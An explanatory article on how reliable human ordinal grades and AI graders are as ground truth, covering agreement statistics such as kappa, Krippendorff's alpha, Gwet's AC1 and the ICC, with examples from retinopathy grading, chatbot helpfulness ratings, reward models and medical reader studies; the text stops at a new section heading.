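# How reliable human ordinal grades and AI graders are as ground truth for evaluating AI and training reward models

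## What is an ordinal label, and where does AI development rely on one?

An ordinal label is a grade chosen from categories in a fixed order, such as none, mild, moderate and severe, or the whole numbers from 1 to 5. People assign these labels when no instrument can make the measurement. For example, an eye doctor grades how far a disease has advanced from a photograph of a retina, and a paid worker rates how helpful a chatbot's reply is. AI developers then treat the grades as correct answers when they test and train models. But two people often grade the same photograph or reply differently, so the answer treated as correct can depend on who graded it.

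Doctors usually grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, on a five-step ordinal scale: no apparent retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Proliferative means that the eye has begun to grow new blood vessels. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO), about 30 specialists settled on the scale at a workshop in April 2002. Datasets of retinal photographs commonly store the steps as the numbers 0 to 4, according to the *Comprehensive Review of Open-Source Fundus Image Databases for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis*.

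For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia, for which about 1,000 workers in the United States rated replies, most of them written by language models. The helpfulness scale also has five steps, stored as 0 to 4.

### Order without distance

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, so any two can be swapped. A list of eye diseases (glaucoma, cataract, retinopathy) is also nominal. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, the numbers can change in any way that keeps their order. Eyes graded 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 could be regraded 0, 1, 5, 6 and 40 and would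 still be in the same order. Changes to temperatures in degrees Celsius must also keep equal differences equal, and masses in kilograms, which have a true zero, allow only a change of unit.

This matters when someone averages the grades. Renumbering the steps without changing their order leaves the median, the grade of the middle item, with the same item, but it can move the mean relative to the items. Stevens wrote that means on an ordinal scale are in error to the extent that the steps differ in size, but he saw no good reason to ban them because they often lead to fruitful results.

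The steps on the retinopathy scale differ a good deal. *Impact of anti-VEGF treatment on development of proliferative diabetic retinopathy* (Moshfeghi, Khurana and colleagues, 2024) used US retina specialists' records to estimate how many eyes at each grade reach the proliferative stage and how many develop macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The eyes had not received anti-VEGF drugs, which doctors inject to slow the disease.

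| Grade at the start | Stored as | Proliferative within 48 months | Macular oedema within 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 7.9% | 27.1% |
| Moderate | 2 | 20.9% | 51.2% |
| Severe | 3 | 46.8% | 60.6% |

Judged by proliferative disease, the step from moderate to severe is twice as large as the step from mild to moderate (26 percentage points against 13). Judged by macular oedema, it is less than half as large (9 against 24). Take one clinic whose patients are half mild and half severe, and another whose patients are all moderate. Both have a mean grade of 2. On these rates the first clinic should expect more eyes to turn proliferative, about 27% against 21%, and yet fewer cases of macular oedema, 44% against 51%. So no renumbering can repair the mean once and for all, because the right spacing depends on what one wants the number to predict. (Some of the study's authors work for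 Regeneron, which sells an anti-VEGF drug, but the comparison between grades does not hang on how well the drug works.)

The unevenness is partly deliberate. *Classification of diabetic retinopathy* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) compares the five steps with the 14 levels of the research scale that they simplify. Moderate covers three research levels, severe covers only one, and proliferative covers everything from level 60 to level 85. According to the AAO, severe disease has its own step because early treatment at that point helps patients with type 2 diabetes. Since the boundaries follow decisions about care, there is no reason to expect them to be evenly spaced.

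### Raters, rubrics and reference standards

The person who assigns a grade is a rater, or a reader when the items are medical images. A rubric is the written rule for what earns each grade. *Classification of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (Wu, Fernandez-Loaiza and colleagues, 2013) sets out the 4:2:1 rule for severe retinopathy. An eye is graded severe if it has haemorrhages in all four quadrants of the retina, beaded veins in two, or abnormal small vessels in one, each at least as marked as in a standard photograph. This is about as concrete as a rubric gets, but a reader still has to judge whether a vein looks as beaded as the one in the photograph. When the beading is clear in one quadrant and doubtful in another, that judgement moves the grade a whole step.

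Rubrics for the same disease also differ. *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale* (Cleland, 2023) prints the international scale beside the Scottish protocol. The international scale grades an eye with a single small haemorrhage as moderate, but the Scottish protocol gives the same eye its lowest grade of disease. Two readers, one trained on each, could therefore disagree about that eye without either making a mistake.

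Helpfulness is harder to define in a rubric. Wang and colleagues had to clarify their guidelines during the work, for example on how to rate a reply's helpfulness when the prompt's instructions were unclear.

A reference standard is the grade that a study treats as correct. It may be one person's reading, a majority vote, or a grade that several raters agree on after discussion. HelpSteer2 built its reference standard by having at least three people rate each reply. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the reply, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed best. It then dropped the replies on which raters still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, the team discarded about half of all ratings. The remaining ratings agree better than the original ones did, but some of that improvement comes from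 removing the ratings that disagreed.

A developer can ask raters for a pairwise preference instead of a grade. This is a judgement of which of two replies is better, and it gives only their order. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen reply may still be wrong, since both may be wrong and one less so. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is, which again produces an ordinal label. They use five steps from "A much better" to "B much better", or eight steps with no midpoint so that the rater cannot declare a tie. Developers often reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

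### Where developers treat the labels as correct

The simplest use of ordinal labels is to test a model. For example, developers run a retinopathy model on photographs that human readers have already graded and count how often the model's grade matches. A mismatch counts as the model's error, even if the reader was wrong.

Developers also use graded photographs to train models. The model predicts a grade for each photograph, and training adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to the recorded grade. If the recorded grade is wrong, training moves the prediction toward the wrong grade. One wrong label among thousands hardly matters, but whether the effects of many wrong labels cancel out depends on the kind of error.

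Developers use labels of reply quality to train reward models, which score replies in place of a person. Wang and colleagues built theirs by adding a final layer to a language model to output five scores for each reply: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained it to minimise the squared distance between those scores and the human ratings. Squared distance treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, the assumption Stevens warned about. This seems to have done little harm here. Their best reward model scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the top result in June 2024. RewardBench tests whether a model gives the better of two replies the higher score, but this check also depends on labels, because someone had to label which reply in each pair was better.

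Developers build reward models mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for shaping a chatbot's behaviour once it can already produce fluent text. They collect pairs of replies from the chatbot, and raters pick the better one in each pair. Developers then train a reward model on these choices, usually with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, until it tends to give the preferred reply the higher score. Next, the chatbot generates many new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Developers use a reward model so that no person has to read these new replies. Lambert argues that this indirect method is necessary because nobody can write down a rule for what makes a good answer, whereas people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. The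 raters' choices are most useful when the replies come from a recent version of the same chatbot, so developers often repeat the cycle.

An AI grader, or LLM judge, is a language model that takes in a reply, often along with a rubric, and returns a grade or a preference. Developers use AI graders to test other models and to supply preferences for training, though according to Lambert the exact balance of human and AI preferences behind the latest models is unknown. To check whether a grader is reliable, researchers compare its output with people's judgments, so human labels again serve as the ground truth. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), an AI grader and human experts marked answers to legal questions from 1 to 5, and 83% of the marks lay within one point of each other. One point is a wide margin on a five-step scale, since a grader that gave every answer a 3 would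 come within one point of every expert mark of 2, 3 or 4. The study's better evidence is that the grader ranked the tested models in nearly the same order as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order.

### Repeatable and right

Reliability is how repeatable a measurement is, and validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI grader that compares pairs of replies and always prefers the first. The grader is perfectly reliable, because it gives the same verdicts every time it is run on the same pairs. But its preferred reply changes whenever the two are swapped, so its verdicts contain no information about quality. Real graders can have a weaker form of this problem. Norman and colleagues found two models, both already in commercial use as graders,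 that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but still markedly favoured one position.

Poor reliability counts against validity, because a reader who grades the same photograph mild on Monday and severe on Thursday must be wrong at least once. But good reliability doesn't establish validity, since a reader can give the same wrong grade both times.

Agreement between different raters has the same limit. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three AI graders scored, from 1 to 5, how well language models reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The AI graders agreed with each other much more than the people did, but their shared pattern of scores matched the human scores poorly. However, the three people agreed on exact scores only slightly better than chance, so their average is an unreliable standard for judging the AI graders.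 All six raters also ranked the three set-ups under test in the same order. A grader can apparently be good enough to rank systems but not to score a single answer, so its validity has to be assessed for a particular purpose.

### Random and systematic error

Random errors vary in direction from one rating to the next, while systematic errors always lean the same way. Suppose a reply deserves a 3 and each rater typically misses by about a point, some too high and some too low. If the raters err independently, the average of four of them typically misses by half a point, and the average of 25 by a fifth of a point. Now suppose every rater also adds half a point to any long reply. Adding more raters doesn't reduce this error, so long replies still score half a point too high on average.

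The difference between random and systematic errors is even larger in training. Nothing in a reply predicts a random error, so a model can learn it only by memorising single examples. A systematic error follows some feature of the reply, which a model can learn as readily as it learns quality. Lambert lists several such features in preference data: length, formatting habits, and flattery of the user's opinions.

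Such errors are hard to prove from the ratings alone. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in the first HelpSteer dataset and 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues take the drop to mean that verbosity influenced their raters less. They may well be right, but a correlation cannot show whether raters favor long replies or long replies are in fact more helpful, and the replies in the two datasets came from different models.

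Whether an error counts as random also depends on the group one averages over. Asking a lenient rater to grade again will not correct her leniency, but in a pool of 1,000 raters, it and a colleague's severity largely cancel. An error that the whole pool shares never cancels. For example, Yang and colleagues note that the seven standard photographs behind the retinopathy grades cover only about 30% of the retina. Readers can therefore all miss the same damage at the edge and still agree perfectly. A wider photograph would help with this error, but more readers would not.

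Disagreement between raters therefore reveals random error but not shared error. Finding shared error requires evidence other than another rater's opinion. For retinopathy, grades can be checked against whether the eye later gets worse. Yang and colleagues report that the research scale predicted which of 3,711 untreated eyes would develop proliferative retinopathy over one, three and five years. They also say that the current scales do not effectively predict macular oedema. That criticism seems a little harsh given the figures from Moshfeghi and colleagues, in which oedema became more common with each grade, but patient data can settle the dispute. A helpfulness rating can seldom be checked against a later event, and the usual check is to ask another rater.

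## How is agreement between raters measured, and what does "moderate" mean?

Once a second rater has graded the same items, a single table can hold both sets of grades. Suppose two readers, A and B, each grade 100 photographs as none, mild or severe, with these hypothetical results:

| | B: none | B: mild | B: severe | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: none** | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| **A: mild** | 6 | 14 | 5 | 25 |
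| **A: severe** | 1 | 6 | 18 | 25 |
| **B's total** | 47 | 28 | 25 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items to which both raters gave the same grade. Those items lie on the diagonal, so here it is 40 + 14 + 18 = 72%. This figure is easy to understand, but it includes matches that would have happened by chance. Reader A graded 50% of the photographs "none" and reader B graded 47% "none". If each had assigned grades at random in the same proportions, both would have chosen "none" for 0.50 × 0.47 = 23.5% of the photographs, "mild" for 7% and "severe" for 6.25%, a total of 36.75%.

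In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic that discounts these lucky matches. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For the table, this gives (0.72 − 0.3675) / (1 − 0.3675) = 0.56, so A and B's agreement is 56% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 0 means that raters agree as often as chance would predict, and a negative kappa means that they agree less often. A kappa of 1 is often impossible because, as Rapallo (2020) points out in *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves*, it requires the two raters' totals for each grade to match. With the totals above, A and B could have agreed on at most 97 photographs, for a kappa of 0.95.

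The same formula measures intra-rater consistency when one person grades the same items twice. In an example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren said whether they had ever smoked a cigarette, first in a questionnaire and then in an interview. 91.5% gave the same answer both times, and kappa was 0.80.

### Partial credit for near misses

Cohen's kappa treats grades as names. A photograph that one reader calls "none" and the other "severe" counts no more heavily than one on which they differ by a single step. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

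κ(weighted) = 1 − Σ uᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ / Σ uᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of items that A graded i and B graded j, qᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance (the share A graded i times the share B graded j), and uᵢⱼ is the penalty. With m grades, the linear penalty is |i − j| / (m − 1) and the quadratic penalty is (i − j)² / (m − 1)². Both are 0 for a match and 1 for the largest possible disagreement.

In the table the readers differ by one step on 25 photographs and by two steps on 3. Chance would give 39 and 24.25.

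| Weights | Penalty for one step | Penalty for two steps | Observed total | Total expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Cohen's kappa) | 1 | 1 | 28 | 63.25 | 0.56 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 1 | 15.5 | 43.75 | 0.65 |
| Quadratic | 0.25 | 1 | 9.25 | 34 | 0.73 |

Many researchers call a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". By that convention, the same grades from A and B show moderate agreement under unweighted kappa and substantial agreement under either kind of weighting.

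Rapallo gives a theoretical reason for using linear weights and another for using quadratic weights. Linear weighted kappa is a weighted average of the kappas from cutting the scale in two at each possible place. The kappa between A and B is 0.66 for whether there is any disease and 0.63 for whether the disease is severe. Their linear weighted kappa of 0.65 averages these, with more weight on the first because chance agreement is lower there. Linear weights therefore suit a study of how well raters agree on where to draw a line. Quadratic weights make kappa nearly identical to the intraclass correlation, a statistic for numerical scores explained in the next part. Neither reason settles which disagreements do the most harm, and Rapallo notes that both schemes can behave oddly on some data.

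Quadratic weights also penalize a one-step disagreement less as the scale gets longer. On a five-step scale the penalty is a sixteenth of the maximum, so raters can match exactly on fairly few items and still get a high value. Both schemes assume that all steps are the same size, which is not true of the retinopathy grades. A team could instead set its own penalties, such as a heavy one for any disagreement that changes the treatment. It should set them before seeing the data, because afterwards it could choose whichever weights give the best label.

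### More raters, missing grades and numerical scores

Many datasets don't fit a two-rater table. A crowd of workers may each rate a few dozen replies, with different workers on each reply. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two raters, but James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language research, notes that it needs the same number of grades for every item. Krippendorff's alpha has no such requirement. According to Krippendorff's own guide, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, it handles any number of raters, missing grades, small samples, and nominal, ordinal or numerical data. The formula starts from disagreement:

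α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared distance between two grades of the same item, and Dₑ is the average squared distance between any two grades in the dataset. Alpha is 0 when the two averages are equal, meaning that grades of the same item differ as much as grades across the whole dataset.

What makes the ordinal version ordinal is its distance. To get from grade c to grade k, one counts all the grades that raters gave from c up to k, and subtracts half of those at each end:

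δ(c,k) = n(c) + … + n(k) − [n(c) + n(k)] / 2

In the example, A and B together gave 97 grades of "none", 53 of "mild" and 50 of "severe". The distance is therefore 97 + 53 − 75 = 75 from "none" to "mild", 51.5 from "mild" to "severe", and 126.5 from "none" to "severe". Squaring these distances and averaging gives Dₒ = 1,559 and Dₑ = 5,706, so alpha is 0.73. Instead of assuming equal steps between grades, this method assumes that the size of a step depends on how common the grades are in the sample.

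Researchers often choose a different distance. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), for example, calculates alpha with a distance that treats scores from 1 to 5 as equally spaced numbers. On the A and B table, that distance also gives an alpha of 0.73, while the nominal distance, which ignores order, gives 0.56. Readers therefore need to know the distance to interpret alpha, just as they need the weights to interpret weighted kappa.

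Alpha also calculates chance agreement from the raters' pooled totals, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own totals. (James describes the two as equivalent for two raters and nominal grades, but in that case alpha comes close to an older statistic, Scott's pi. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives both formulas.) The difference matters when one rater is stricter. If two raters each pass half of 100 essays and agree on 60 of them, kappa and alpha are both 0.20. If one rater passes 70 and the other 30, and they still agree on 60, all 40 disagreements run in the same direction. Kappa then rises to 0.31, while alpha stays at 0.20. One can defend the higher value by arguing that a consistent difference in strictness is easier to correct than scattered disagreement. But alpha is the better choice for anyone who plans to use either rater's passes without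 correction.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the usual choice when researchers treat scores as numbers. It splits the variance in scores into real differences between items, differences in how generously raters score, and everything else, which counts as error.

ICC = V(items) / [V(items) + V(raters) + V(error)]

This version, which James lists as ICC(2,1), measures absolute agreement. A second version, ICC(3,1), leaves out V(raters) and so measures only consistency. If the items' scores have a variance of 1 and one of two raters always marks exactly one point lower than the other, the consistency version gives 1.00 and the absolute version gives 0.67. An ordinary correlation would also be 1.00, which is why James treats correlations as measures of association rather than agreement. When each item has its own random set of raters, as in most crowd work, the design cannot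 separate raters' generosity from error, and ICC(1,1) is the appropriate version.

| Statistic | Raters | Grades | A and B's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two | Any | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Names, order ignored | 0.56 |
| Linear weighted kappa | Two | Ordered | 0.65 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Two | Ordered | 0.73 |
| Ordinal alpha | Two or more, gaps allowed | Ordered | 0.73 |
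| ICC, absolute agreement | Two or more | Numerical | 0.73 |

### When one grade is much more common

Kappa is most disputed when nearly all items deserve the same grade. In this example, two pairs of raters sort 100 photographs into healthy and diseased, and each pair agrees on 85.

| | Grades equally common | "Healthy" much more common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say healthy | 43 | 80 |
| Only A says healthy | 8 | 10 |
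| Only B says healthy | 7 | 5 |
| Both say diseased | 42 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 78% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Kappa for the second pair falls by more than half, to 0.32, because raters who say "healthy" most of the time will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha falls just as far, also to 0.32.

Some statisticians call this a paradox and blame kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) argues that kappa may mislead once one of two outcomes makes up more than about 60% of cases, and recommends a coefficient from the statistician Kilem Gwet instead. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa with a different idea of luck. Gwet supposes that each rater is certain about some items and tosses a coin for the others. Two raters can then match by luck only on items where at least one of them tossed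 a coin, and on those they match half the time. Coin tosses would produce about as many "diseased" as "healthy", so Gwet takes lopsided totals as a sign that the raters seldom guessed. If π is the average share of items that the two raters call diseased, the formula is:

AC1 = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

For the second pair, π is 0.125 and pₑ is only 0.22, so the coefficient rises to 0.81. Gwet also devised AC2, a weighted version for ordinal grades. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, argues that kappa is flawed because its chance agreement can reach nearly 1, when it should never exceed 0.5.

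Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reject this. They point out that 2π(1 − π) is how often two independent raters would *disagree* if both called the same share of items positive, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. In their best example, two raters each call 90% of items positive. If they never call the same item negative, they disagree on 20% of items, the most possible, and agree on the other 80%. At this lowest possible level of agreement, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

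A value of 0.76 is hard to accept as a measure of agreement beyond chance when no result could be worse, so Vach and Gerke have the stronger argument on this point. A third coefficient, Bennett's S, assumes that chance spreads grades evenly, however the raters grade. It gives 0.70 for both pairs in the table, but with two grades it only rescales percent agreement, so it adds no information.

Still, kappa's critics are right that it depends on how common a disease is as well as on the raters' skill. Suppose two raters each grade about 90% of diseased eyes and 90% of healthy eyes correctly, and err independently. In a clinic where half of the eyes are diseased, they agree on 82% of eyes, with a kappa of 0.64. In a screening programme where a tenth are diseased, they again agree on 82%, but kappa drops to 0.39. The raters are equally skilled in both settings, but their positive grades are less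 reliable in the screening programme. When one rater calls an eye diseased, the other agrees 50% of the time there, compared with 82% in the clinic. Kappa therefore describes a set of grades better than it describes the raters' skill, and one shouldn't compare kappas from populations with very different rates of disease.

The ICC depends on the mix of items in a similar way. If the raters' errors and the items' true scores both have a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.5. If the same raters grade items of more similar quality, whose true scores have a variance of 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.2. So when a chatbot stops giving terrible answers, reported agreement about its answers will probably fall, even if the raters work just as carefully.

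When data are skewed, percent agreement is worth reporting as well. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports it for AI graders because in some of its settings nearly every verdict on whether a model refused a request is "no". Reporting agreement on the rare grade alone also helps. In the second column of the table, A called 10 photographs diseased and B called 15, but they agreed on only 5 of them, which shows the problem more plainly than either 0.32 or 0.81.

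### Where "moderate" comes from

The verbal labels come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), which is mostly about a general method for testing hypotheses about agreement. To keep their wording consistent, they named ranges of kappa: below 0 is poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. They gave no evidence for these boundaries, which they called "clearly arbitrary" and offered as benchmarks for discussing one example.

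Later writers have credited Landis and Koch with a stronger endorsement of the scale than they gave beside their table of labels. For example, *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics* says they recommended it as a guideline for practitioners.

In the example, two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, sorted patients' records into certain, probable, possible and doubtful multiple sclerosis. They chose the same category for 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients. The Winnipeg neurologist classified 84 of these patients as certain, while his colleague classified 44 that way. Cohen's kappa for these records is 0.21 without weights, at the bottom of "fair", and 0.52 with quadratic weights, which is "moderate". The label therefore depends on the weights, even for the data for which Landis and Koch made the labels.

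Other authors set different thresholds. Krippendorff advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. He adds that the minimum should be higher when a mistaken conclusion would do more harm. For the ICC, many researchers follow Koo and Li, who call a value below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and anything higher excellent. *Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale Using AI-Based Therapeutic Recommendations*, a study of AI advice on treating urological cancers, presents their scale alongside that of Landis and Koch.

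Readers A and B scored 0.73 on three different statistics, and each has its own scale:

| Statistic | Scale | What 0.73 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Landis and Koch | "Substantial" |
| ICC | Koo and Li | "Moderate" |
| Ordinal alpha | Krippendorff | Tentative conclusions only |

The first two rows conflict because quadratic weighted kappa and this ICC are practically the same quantity. The same level of agreement can be called "substantial" if a team reports it as a kappa, but not if it reports it as an ICC.

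The Landis and Koch labels are more misleading when applied to AC1. Vach and Gerke object to the practice because AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often much higher. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) repeats the warning, though it offers AC1 as an alternative for rare diseases. The practice continues in *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (2026), where two raters' decisions had a kappa of 0.63, labeled "substantial", and an AC1 of 0.885, labeled "almost perfect".

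A "moderate" kappa, between 0.41 and 0.60, means that raters agree on about 70% to 80% of items when there are two equally common grades. If the raters are equally accurate and err independently, each is right about 82% to 89% of the time. That may be good enough for a survey of attitudes, but it would be alarming in a screening programme. If the raters share errors, they could be right much less often and still agree just as well. The label "moderate" doesn't indicate the rate of agreement, the raters' accuracy or whether they share errors. A kappa of 0.5 on a skewed sample, or on a five-step scale with quadratic weights, corresponds to quite different rates of agreement.

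### One rater or the average of several

All the statistics so far describe single grades. But many datasets keep only an average, in which random errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, gives the reliability of the average of k raters when a single rater has reliability ρ:

ρ(k) = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For nine raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.5, the formula gives 4.5 / 5 = 0.90. It follows from the definition of the ICC. A reliability of 0.5 means that a single rater's errors have the same variance as the real differences between items. Averaging nine independent errors cuts their variance to a ninth, and 1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.90. The first few raters help most. Two raters would give 0.67 and four would give 0.80, but going from 0.90 to 0.95 takes ten more raters, for a total of 19.

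Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on WordSim-353, a dataset in which 13 people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers use only the average rating for each pair. A single rating has a reliability of 0.59, which looks weak, but the average of 13 has a reliability of 0.95. To check that such averages are repeatable, Wong and Paritosh had online workers rate the same pairs in two new rounds, with 13 ratings per pair each time. Between the two rounds, alpha was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for the 13-rater averages. The formula predicted nearly the same increase in reliability from only two ratings per pair. This is good evidence, but it comes from one fairly simple task.

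Wong and Paritosh say that language researchers usually report the reliability of a single rater even when everyone uses the averaged ratings, which understates the reliability of the data. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and apply the reliability of an average to a single rater. The urological study calculated its ICC for the mean of two raters. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single-rater ICC of 0.60 becomes 0.75 for the mean of two, which reaches the boundary between "moderate" and "good" on Koo and Li's scale without any improvement in the raters. The higher value is correct for anyone who will use the mean of two ratings, but not for a clinic where a single doctor will do the rating. Wong and Paritosh ask researchers to report both figures, since the single-rater figure describes the labelling process and the averaged figure describes the finished data.

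The formula applies to means, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. It also assumes that raters are interchangeable, with equal reliability and independent errors. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to a panel of five AI graders from different companies, and therefore presents the result as an approximate upper bound. A more serious problem is that the formula counts errors the raters share, such as giving extra credit for long replies, as reliability. An average score can therefore reach a reliability of 0.90 partly because the raters all reward length.

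### What a study should report

The full table of grades is the most useful thing a study can publish. From the table at the start of this section, a reader can calculate every two-rater coefficient above, see that A and B rarely differ by two steps, and check whether one of them is stricter. A reader can't reconstruct the table from any one of those coefficients. When there are too many raters for one table, publishing the individual grades with anonymous rater labels allows the same calculations and checks.

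James next asks for the exact statistic and its settings: the weights for weighted kappa, the distance for alpha, and the version of the ICC, including whether it refers to one rater or to an average. James also asks how many raters graded each item and how the team handled missing grades. Papers often omit these details. James cites a review by Klie and colleagues of 591 language datasets, which found that many papers report a kappa-type coefficient without accounting for unequal grade frequencies, sample size or the raters' expertise.

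Any coefficient also needs a confidence interval, because samples of doubly graded items tend to be small. For A and B's 100 photographs, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for Cohen's kappa of about 0.42 to 0.69, so agreement could be "moderate" or "substantial" even after the weights are chosen. Quadrupling the number of photographs would halve the interval's width. Intervals are wider for skewed samples. The pair with a kappa of 0.32 has an interval from about 0.06 to 0.58, because only 20 of its 100 photographs looked diseased to either rater. A p-value can't replace the interval, because it tests only whether raters agree more than chance would predict, and raters who understood the instructions can be expected to do that.

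## How far do trained readers agree on medical images?

In a reader study, several trained people grade the same images without seeing each other's grades. Published levels of agreement range from barely better than chance to nearly perfect. Some of this spread comes from the readers and the diseases, and some from the design of each study.

Many reader studies concern cancer. Pathologists sort prostate tumours into five groups, mainly by how far the glands have lost their normal structure. In *A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading* (Singhal, Soni and colleagues, 2022), two specialists in urological disease and two general pathologists graded the same biopsies. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is an early breast cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts, and pathologists grade it from 1 to 3. *Deep learning-based grading of ductal carcinoma in situ in breast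 histopathology images* (Wetstein, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2021) compared grades from two pathologists and a pathology assistant. For *Prognostic value of histopathological DCIS features* (2020), Groen, Hudecek and colleagues recruited 38 raters from laboratories across Europe and gave them no instructions, to stay close to daily practice.

In *Beyond Cancer Detection*, Di Grezia, Nazzaro and colleagues (2025) asked experienced radiologists to grade contrast mammograms, which are breast X-rays taken after a dye injection. The radiologists graded breast density and background enhancement, which is how strongly healthy tissue takes up the dye, on four steps each. In *Grading of Castleman Disease Histopathology with an Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning Model*, Morrison, O’Fallon and colleagues (2026) studied a rare lymph node disorder with six microscopic features that pathologists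 grade from 0 to 3. In *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy*, Avram, Shwartz and colleagues (2026) asked graders at two centres whether retinal scans showed advanced atrophy, a yes-or-no label rather than an ordinal one.

| Study | Grades | Readers | Items | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Prostate cancer | 2 specialists, 2 generalists | 425 biopsies | Quadratic weighted kappa, by pair | 0.89 between specialists, 0.69 between generalists, 0.50–0.59 across |
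| Wetstein and colleagues | DCIS, per patient | 3 | 50 patients | Quadratic weighted kappa, by pair | 0.72–0.77 |
| Wetstein and colleagues | DCIS, per lesion | 3 | 1,001 lesions in the same patients | Quadratic weighted kappa, by pair | 0.42–0.58 |
| Groen and colleagues | DCIS, per patient | 38, about 14 per slide | 342 patients | Alpha and AC2, linear weights | 0.34 and 0.52 |
| Di Grezia and colleagues | Breast density; background enhancement | 5 | 213 women | Fleiss' kappa | 0.68; 0.54 |
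| Morrison and colleagues | Castleman disease | 7, each against a two-expert consensus | A subset of 544 slides | Alpha | 0.20–0.95 |
| Avram and colleagues | Retinal atrophy, yes or no | 2 centres | 200 scans | Fleiss' kappa | 0.65 |

These results aren't directly comparable because the studies used different agreement statistics. Fleiss' kappa gives no credit for near misses, while quadratic weights give a lot. Breast density, at 0.68, looks harder to grade than DCIS in a patient, at 0.72 to 0.77, but the order could reverse under a common statistic. Groen and colleagues got 0.34 or 0.52 from the same grades, depending on the statistic. In *Strategy to Improve Diagnostic Performance of Hepatic Steatosis Grading Using Ultrasound* (2026), three radiologists grading fatty liver had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 and an average pairwise weighted kappa of 0.43.

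Measured agreement also depends on whether a reader is compared with another reader or with a consensus, which can be easier to match. Morrison and colleagues compared each reader with a consensus. In the prostate study, the two generalists scored 0.71 and 0.65 against the panel's consensus but no more than 0.59 against either specialist, partly because their own grades had helped to form the consensus. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* cites a review of 12 studies of DCIS grading in which kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.78, and warns that these values are not directly comparable. Comparisons within a single study are safer because the images and the statistic stay the same.

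### How much of the disagreement lies within one reader?

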